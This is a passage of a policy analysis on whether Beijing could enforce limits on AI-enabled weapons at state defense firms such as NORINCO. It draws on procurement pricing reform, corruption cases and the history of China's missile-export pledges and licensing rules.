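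In 2019 the State Council and the CMC introduced new rules for setting and negotiating military prices. As a result, the PLA made more use of tenders, competitive negotiations and requests for quotations, though it continued to buy from single suppliers, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Wydatki obronne rosną, a przychody firm spadają. Kłopoty chińskiej zbrojeniówki* (2026). The article draws on an analysis that Lucie Béraud-Sudreau and Meia Nouwens of the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) published on November 5, 2026.

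The lower prices reached the corporate groups' subsidiaries and subcontractors. Hengyu Xintong, a subcontractor to AVIC, said they affected its 2023 results, and CASIC's subsidiary Beijing Aerospace Changfeng also recorded price cuts. China North Communications Technology, part of NORINCO, attributed a fall in revenue to the new pricing mechanism.

The pricing reform is good evidence that the State Council and the CMC can impose a rule that costs the defense industry money. It also weakens the claim that the split between the two bodies prevents them from acting together. But a lower price needs little enforcement, because the PLA just pays less. A limit on automatic firing would need engineers to change the software and inspectors to check that they have. The pricing reform also served the PLA's interests, whereas a limit on its weapons might not.

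### The fall in revenues

Béraud-Sudreau and Nouwens compared the companies' defense revenues in constant 2015 yuan, which removes the effect of inflation. They used financial statements and estimates of the share of each company's sales that was military.

| Company | Period | Change in defense revenue |
|---|---|---|
| AVIC | 2021–2025 | +18% |
| NORINCO | 2021–2025 | −10% |
| CASC | 2021–2025 | −14% |
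| CASIC | 2019–2023 | −4% |

CETC's revenue jumped, which the IISS attributes mainly to its takeover of the telecommunications group Potevio in 2021. China's defense spending rose 32 percent in real terms over five years. If NORINCO's revenue had kept pace with that spending, it would have been almost 50 percent higher.

Other figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) show a sharper but shorter fall. The Chinese companies' arms revenue fell 10 percent in 2024, and NORINCO's fell 31 percent to $14 billion, the Taipei Times reported. Nan Tian of SIPRI said corruption allegations had led to major contracts being postponed or cancelled. Leadership changes at NORINCO and CASC led to government reviews and project delays, and AVIC delivered aircraft more slowly.

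The Chinese companies' arms revenues then partly recovered, growing by 3.2 percent in 2025, according to *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-producing and Military Services Companies, 2025* (Guiberteau Ricard, Tian and colleagues, 2026). That was the slowest growth of any country the ranking lists separately, and well below the 7.7 percent for the top 100 as a whole. Béraud-Sudreau and Nouwens expect the companies' difficulties to pass as the purges die down and the new five-year plan brings orders.

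The falls in revenue do not prove that Beijing firmly controls its arms makers. Revenue can drop because the PLA negotiates lower prices, which looks like deliberate control, but it can also drop because investigators have frozen a project or a factory is late. CSIS, a think tank in Washington, also cautions that Chinese state companies probably price their products differently from private companies elsewhere, so their revenue is an imperfect measure of what they deliver.

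The figures are even weaker evidence of whether companies follow technical requirements. Whether NORINCO earns 10 percent less or the same amount, it could be following every PLA specification or quietly ignoring a few. The figures do suggest that the central leadership will accept disruption to weapons programs for a goal it cares about, so a year's delay to a vehicle would not by itself rule out an AI limit.

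### The corruption cases

In August 2026 a court in Sichuan sentenced Zhang Jianhua, a former deputy head of SASTIND, to ten years in prison, according to China Daily's *Ex-defense official sentenced to 10 years in jail for bribery* (2026). The court found that he had taken more than 55 million yuan (about $8 million) in bribes between 2008 and 2025, some of it after he retired. Reuters' *China sentences former defence industry regulator to 10 years for graft* (2026) adds that he had run SASTIND's center for reviewing military projects and had helped people with administrative approvals and equity investments.

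Zhang's duties were close to those an AI limit would require. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch*, report that he had long-standing authority over project review, budgets and audits, and for a time over military exports. If SASTIND had to certify that a vehicle waits for human confirmation, an official in a similar job would probably handle the certification, and a company willing to pay for an ordinary approval might pay for that one too.

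The cases also involve company leaders. Rzeczpospolita reports that a court found He Wenzhong, a deputy head of CETC, guilty of taking money and benefits worth 289 million yuan. The Party expelled Tan Ruisong, a former chairman of AVIC, in February 2025. A year later the legislature removed his successor, Zhou Xinmin, from his seat, though removal is not a conviction.

Morris and colleagues interpret the cases as an effort to tighten discipline in the defense industry, partly to control costs and make weapons more reliable. They see no public sign that the cases are directly linked to the purges of senior CMC leaders. If they are right, a regulator or chairman who defies the central leadership takes a serious personal risk.

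The same cases also show how long defiance can go unnoticed. Zhang took bribes for 17 years, in an agency whose work included auditing. Investigators could trace the payments once they looked, but an engineer who leaves a forbidden function in a program may leave no payment to trace. The charges in these reports concern bribes and abuse of position, not breaches of technical limits on weapons.

Fear of investigation could lead managers to follow every written instruction, including any limit in the contract. It could also lead them to avoid reporting that a vehicle has failed its test, or to put off decisions that investigators might later question. Research cited by the IISS found that replacing so many senior people had delayed, stopped or ended projects.

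Outside checks would do little to correct these problems. Transparency International, an anti-corruption organization, rates the corruption risk in China's defense institutions as very high and describes procurement as secretive. It gives China 14 out of 100 for financial controls, 22 for political controls, and a better 63 for personnel management. It also finds that tight executive control leaves little room for external oversight.

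### Unified state or fragmented authority

Scholars of Chinese politics have long disagreed about how far the center's control extends in practice. In *The "China, Inc." Challenge to Global Trade Governance* (2016), Mark Wu of Harvard Law School describes an economy in which SASAC, the state planners, the state banks and the Party's control of appointments form one structure. Wu does not claim that officials direct every business decision. But in such a system, it matters less which ministry first made a promise, because the Party can pass instructions through several channels.

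Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai, in *Party-State Capitalism in China* (2021), argue that the Party has extended its role in companies under Xi and blurred the line between state and private business. If so, Party control should be even stronger in the defense conglomerates, whose chairmen the Party chooses. But their work is about political control of the economy, and a politically loyal company can still fail to change its software.

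By contrast, *Policy Making in China* (1988), Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg's study of large energy projects, found that authority below the top leaders was fragmented. Agencies of equal rank could not give each other binding orders, so officials had to bargain until they reached enough agreement to go ahead. MOST and the CMC's equipment buyers fit that description well, since neither can command the other.

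Tai Ming Cheung, a specialist on China's defense industry at the University of California San Diego, has described similar fragmentation among the industry's regulators, companies and military customers. In his account, projects that involve more than one of these groups often need top leaders to intervene. This helps explain why major weapons programs with the leaders' backing can move quickly while routine coordination is slow.

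China's 2007 anti-satellite test may support this side of the debate. The foreign ministry took 12 days to publicly confirm it. In *China's Space Odyssey* (2007), Bates Gill and Martin Kleiber argued that the PLA had probably conducted the test without consulting other key parts of the government. Alternatively, the leaders may have approved the test, and diplomats were waiting for instructions. The public record does not show which explanation is right.

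Since these accounts of fragmentation were written, Xi has replaced many commanders and defense executives, created or upgraded Party commissions, and reorganized the PLA's equipment system. But some of the old problems remain, even by Chinese accounts. Lin (2026), in *Can China’s aerospace industry overcome ‘execution gap’ in modernisation goals?*, reports that researchers have identified four challenges that could undermine Beijing's plan for a modern military by 2030. An "execution gap" between plans and results suggests that orders from the top don't automatically produce working equipment.

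On both views, Xi could order the PLA to require human confirmation for every target, and MOST could not. The views differ on what would happen if MOST promised this and Xi said nothing. On the unified view, officials at SASTIND or the CMC might take the promise as a sign of what the leadership wants and begin to adjust their requirements. On the fragmented view, they would wait for instructions from their own superiors, and NORINCO would keep building the vehicle specified in its contract.

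The pricing reform fits the unified view, but it began with a joint decision by the State Council and the CMC, not with a civilian agency's statement. There is no public case of the PLA or SASTIND changing a weapon's AI because the CAC or MOST had made a promise abroad. Secrecy could hide such a change, so the lack of a public case is only moderate evidence that none has happened. A foreign negotiator who wants the promise to cover NORINCO's vehicle would do better to ask for the CMC's written instruction than to rely on officials to infer one.

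## Missile-export pledges as a precedent

Missile exports are the best-documented case of Chinese defense companies having to keep a promise that a civilian ministry made abroad. In November 2000, the Foreign Ministry promised that China would not help other countries develop nuclear-capable ballistic missiles. The ministry could not give orders to NORINCO, a state-owned arms company, and the State Council took 21 months to turn the promise into binding rules. In May 2003, nine months after the rules were issued, the United States sanctioned NORINCO for allegedly helping Iran's missile program.

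### The assurances of the 1990s

In the 1980s China supplied complete ballistic missile systems to Iran, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Syria (Lieggi, *From Proliferator to Model Citizen?*, 2010). It did so partly for money, because Deng Xiaoping's reforms made the defense industries raise much of their own funding, and foreign sales kept their factories open (Medeiros, *Chasing the Dragon*, RAND Corporation, 2005).

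In November 1991 China told the United States that it intended to abide by the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). Its members restrict exports of missiles that can carry a 500-kilogram payload at least 300 kilometers, along with the technology to make them. China did not join the MTCR, but it confirmed the assurance in a letter to President George H. W. Bush in the spring of 1992.

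China Precision Machinery Import-Export Corporation (CPMIEC), a state-owned company that sells missiles abroad for other state-owned firms, was one of the companies behind the exports. It transferred the M-11 missile to Pakistan in the early 1990s, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Hearing on "China's Nuclear Forces"*. The organization that developed the M-11 is now part of CASIC, so CPMIEC's conduct concerned the aerospace groups too. The United States sanctioned CPMIEC in 1991 and imposed sanctions over the M-11 transfers in 1993.

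A joint US-China statement in October 1994 made the assurance more precise. China agreed to judge missiles by their "inherent capability", according to *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Without this standard, a seller could stay under the 300-kilometer limit by quoting a missile's range with a heavy warhead, even if it would fly farther with a lighter one.

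Lieggi writes that by the middle of the decade, Beijing had stopped approving transfers of complete missile systems, but large defense companies went on exporting missile-related technology. China's controls on those exports were internal orders. Chinese diplomats assured their American counterparts that lists of restricted items existed but refused to show them, so outsiders could not tell what a company was forbidden to sell.

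### The pledge of 2000 and the regulations of 2002

On November 21, 2000, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson declared that China had "no intention to assist, in any way, any country" in developing ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. The statement used the Missile Technology Control Regime's limits of a 500-kilogram payload and a 300-kilometer range (Disarmament Diplomacy, *China Missile Export & US Sanctions Announcements*, 2000). China also promised to publish a comprehensive list of controlled items "at an early date."

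In return, the United States resumed processing applications from American companies to launch satellites on Chinese rockets and agreed not to punish China for past missile transfers to Pakistan and Iran, as Scoblic reported in *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* (2000). The launch business gave CASC a commercial interest in the pledge.

The pledge alone did not stop the transfers. In September 2001 the United States imposed new sanctions because a Chinese company had transferred missile technology to Pakistan, the Congressional Research Service (2002) reported. By August 2002 China had still not published its list, and the United States maintained that Chinese exports were violating the pledge, according to the Arms Control Association.

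Premier Zhu Rongji signed the State Council's *Regulations on Export Control of Missiles and Missile-related Items and Technologies* on August 22, 2002. The Los Angeles Times reported in *China Sets Regulations for Technology Exports* that state media announced them three days later, as US Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage arrived in Beijing to prepare for a presidential summit. China had resisted such rules for years, Medeiros writes, because it linked missile exports to American arms sales to Taiwan. Liu Jieyi, a senior Chinese official, presented the regulations in *Briefing by Director General Liu Jieyi on New Export Controls for Missiles* (2002) as a way to carry out China's existing policy.

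The regulations required exporters to register and to get a license for anything on the published list. The list, as China Daily reprinted it, began with complete missiles, rockets and drones above the MTCR's limits. It also covered specially designed software for modeling and simulating missile systems, so the regulations already controlled some items that a company could export without shipping anything physical.

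Two other articles covered unlisted items. Article 16 applied the rules to these items if the exporter knew, or should have known, that the buyer would use them in a program to develop the listed missiles. Article 17 let the trade ministry place temporary controls on unlisted items, but only with the approval of both the State Council and the Central Military Commission (CMC). Broader regulations on exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, replaced the missile rules in December 2024.

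### How the license system worked

Under the system Medeiros described in 2005, a company that wanted to sell a controlled missile component first registered with the commerce ministry, for three years at a time. It then applied for a license for each sale. The application included the contract, the technical specifications and certificates from the buyer stating who would use the item and for what. The buyer also had to guarantee that it would not pass the item on.

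The ministry had 45 days to decide. If the sale could significantly affect national security or the public interest, the application went to the State Council and the CMC, which had no deadline. After approval, customs officers checked the goods against the license before export.

Exports of complete missiles went through a separate process under the Commission for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (COSTIND), SASTIND's predecessor. A company needed approval for the proposal, then approval for the contract, and then a license. Only nine companies, including NORINCO and CPMIEC, could export weapons.

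| Body | Role in missile exports, as of 2005 |
|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | Interpreted China's promises and advised on the effects abroad |
| Commerce ministry | Registered exporters, licensed dual-use items and led investigations |
| COSTIND | Licensed complete missiles and other weapons |
| PLA General Armament Department | Advised when an export might affect the PLA's own capabilities |
| State Council and CMC | Decided the most important cases |
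| Customs | Checked licenses and goods at the border |
| Ministry of Public Security | Investigated suspected crimes |

In 1992 China set up a small group for sensitive arms sales at the level of the State Council and the CMC, led jointly by a general and a vice premier. Civilian and military officials were therefore meeting to decide on individual sales well before the Foreign Ministry made its pledge. No comparable group for AI in weapons is publicly known.

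Enforcement was much weaker than the rules. The commerce ministry's export control division had eight to ten people, and the ministry's main task was to promote trade. COSTIND had a similar conflict of interest, because it also existed to help the arms industry grow. Medeiros doubted that commerce officials had the political backing to investigate companies such as NORINCO, which can have the same rank as a ministry.

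The published cases support his doubts. Between 2006 and 2008 the commerce ministry named three companies that had broken export rules, all of them private. It reported fines of 10,000 to 450,000 yuan, and one company lost its right to export sensitive goods for two years. Lieggi concluded that the system seemed unable or unwilling to control large state-owned enterprises with political connections.

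### The sanctions on NORINCO

In May 2003 the US government determined that NORINCO had engaged in "missile technology proliferation activities." The State Department's notice, *Imposition of Nonproliferation Measures on an Entity in China* (2003), barred federal agencies from buying from the company and banned its exports to the United States for two years. The notice gave no details of the offense. The Washington Times (2003) reported that NORINCO had allegedly transferred specialty steel to Iran about two months after the 2002 regulations took effect.

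China denied the accusation. The Foreign Ministry said that China had consistently opposed the spread of weapons of mass destruction and the rockets that carry them. It also called the sanctions unreasonable, according to VOA. The US government has not published the evidence behind its decision, so outsiders cannot judge how strong that evidence was.

More sanctions followed within months. In June the United States penalized NORINCO, CPMIEC and three other Chinese companies under a law on transfers to Iran, and in July it imposed further sanctions on CPMIEC with no end date, as the Arms Control Association reported in *U.S. Imposes Sanctions on China, North Korea*. By Lieggi's count, the United States sanctioned NORINCO eight times between 2002 and 2005.

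NORINCO responded by building an internal compliance program to check sales before agreeing to them. The company worked with the commerce and foreign ministries to find weaknesses and brought in outside experts to train its staff. It then began promoting the program as a model for other Chinese companies.

The American import ban ended in May 2005, but other sanctions remained. In 2007 a State Department official told Chinese officials that companies could choose a "good path" to public recognition and sanctions relief, and proposed NORINCO as the test case. A leaked cable from the U.S. Embassy in Beijing, *07BEIJING5360* (2007), describes the offer. The United States lifted the remaining sanctions that year and publicly recognized the company's efforts in 2008.

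### Whether the companies' conduct changed

NORINCO told American diplomats in April 2007 that it was giving up sales to Iran. According to *Exploring the Changing Role of Chinese Entities in WMD Proliferation* (Salisbury and Jones, 2016), the company also told them that an employee responsible for the Iranian business was causing trouble because his bonuses were disappearing. NORINCO could have invented this, but it suggests that the company had turned down real orders.

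A month earlier, however, the United States had accused NORINCO of sending conventional weapons to Iran, according to the U.S. Embassy in Beijing's *China Informed of Possible Sanctions on NORINCO and China Shipbuilding* (2007). Chinese officials answered that they still strongly opposed sanctions based on American domestic law. NORINCO may have become more careful about missile technology before it did about other weapons.

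Salisbury and Jones found that US sanctions on state-owned Chinese companies fell after 2002 and almost stopped between 2009 and 2014. In 2015 a senior American official, Thomas Countryman, told the Senate that these companies were "out of the business" of supplying such technology to North Korea and Iran. Private firms had taken over the trade.

Counting sanctions is a poor way to measure exports, though, because the number also depends on who is in office in Washington. Salisbury and Jones attribute much of the rise after 2001 to John Bolton, a State Department official who strongly favored sanctions and left the department in 2005. Some of the later decline may reflect his departure rather than better behavior in China.

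The improvement also did not extend to every company. CPMIEC accounted for all the US sanctions on China's large state-owned companies between 2006 and 2013, and it was still on the US sanctions list in April 2026, according to the database entry *China National Precision Machinery Import/Export Corporation* (2026). In January 2022 the United States sanctioned CASC's First Academy and CASIC's Fourth Academy over missile technology, according to Grevatt (2022). The Fourth Academy includes the organization that developed the M-11.

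### Why NORINCO changed

Neither the pledge nor the 2002 regulations alone can explain the change. American officials reported new transfers after each, and no Chinese authority is known to have punished NORINCO. The company developed its compliance program once sanctions were costing it money.

NORINCO had a lot to lose from US sanctions because it sold civilian goods as well as weapons. Its exports to the United States fell by $100 million a year under the sanctions, and company officials put the total cost at $200 million by 2006. After the sanctions ended, it sold Americans garden lights and wind turbine parts, and these exports reached almost $70 million in 2009. A compliance official at another state-owned company told Salisbury and Jones that US sanctions had also first prompted his firm's interest in a compliance program.

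The same pledge and regulations applied to CPMIEC, and the United States sanctioned it repeatedly, yet the accusations continued. CPMIEC's main business was selling missiles, so losing American customers presumably hurt it much less than it hurt NORINCO. This suggests that sanctions worked on NORINCO largely because it wanted access to the US market. But two companies are a small sample, and one of the transfers attributed to CPMIEC may have been a single official's private dealing.

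The regulations still mattered. They gave NORINCO's compliance staff a list to check sales against and two ministries a reason to help them. They also meant that a manager who refused a sale to Iran was obeying Chinese law rather than following American wishes, which is hard to defend inside a Chinese arms company.

Beijing also had its own reasons. Medeiros reports that Chinese officials increasingly saw the spread of these weapons as a danger to China, especially after the attacks of September 11, 2001. NORINCO executives said they wanted to improve the company's image. Salisbury and Jones consider reputation a real motive, but a weaker one than the risk of sanctions. They add that compliance officers at state-owned companies often struggled to get money and support from their managers.

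### Export restraint and AI restraint compared

Other countries could often see violations of export controls, a great advantage that limits on domestic AI would lack. A missile part has a foreign buyer and has to cross a border. In all three cases that the commerce ministry publicized between 2006 and 2008, the lead apparently came from the United States, giving Chinese officials a particular company or shipment to investigate.

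If NORINCO's engineers changed the software that determines when a vehicle may fire, nothing would cross a border, and a foreign government would probably have no tip to pass on. The closest equivalent of a customs inspection would be the PLA's acceptance test, but those inspectors work for the PLA, which is the customer.

Even missile exports were open to dispute. Press reports in the early 1990s alleged that Pakistan had received complete M-11 missiles, but the US sanctions of 1993 covered only a less serious category of missile technology. A Senate committee later accused the Clinton administration of delaying the intelligence findings that could have led to harsher penalties. If the US government could not settle publicly whether another country had received missiles, it would have far more trouble with a software setting inside a Chinese vehicle.

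The two kinds of restraint also differ in what the companies stand to lose. When NORINCO gave up a sale to Iran, it lost the profit but kept the PLA as its main customer. If it refused to build automatic firing into a vehicle, it could lose the PLA's order. Export limits met some military resistance because companies run by the PLA once earned money by selling weapons abroad. But keeping a missile out of Pakistan does not weaken the PLA, while its commanders may believe that limiting their own AI would weaken it.

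American pressure would probably achieve less now. CETC's 28th Institute and CASC's publicly traded drone business are already under US restrictions, so Washington has less to threaten them with. It could offer relief instead, as it did with satellite launches in 2000 and with NORINCO in 2007. But to know whether a company had earned relief, American officials would need evidence of what its engineers were doing.

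The wording of a pledge also matters. Medeiros found that China wrote export rules sooner when a treaty spelled out what they had to cover. The Chemical Weapons Convention was detailed, and China issued its first rules in 1995, before ratifying it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was vaguer. China joined it in 1992 but issued regulations on nuclear equipment exports only in 1997, after a sale of magnets to Pakistan's nuclear program had become public.

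The missile pledge had numbers that a licensing officer could apply. China's statements about prudence and human control in AI have none, so an official could not use those statements to refuse a license or reject a vehicle.

The precedent applies most directly to exports of AI weapons. If China promised not to sell armed vehicles that can fire without a person's confirmation, SASTIND could refuse an export license and customs officers could stop the shipment. Foreign governments might also be able to examine a vehicle after delivery. NORINCO could comply by removing this capability from the vehicles it exports, while the PLA continued to buy vehicles that have it.
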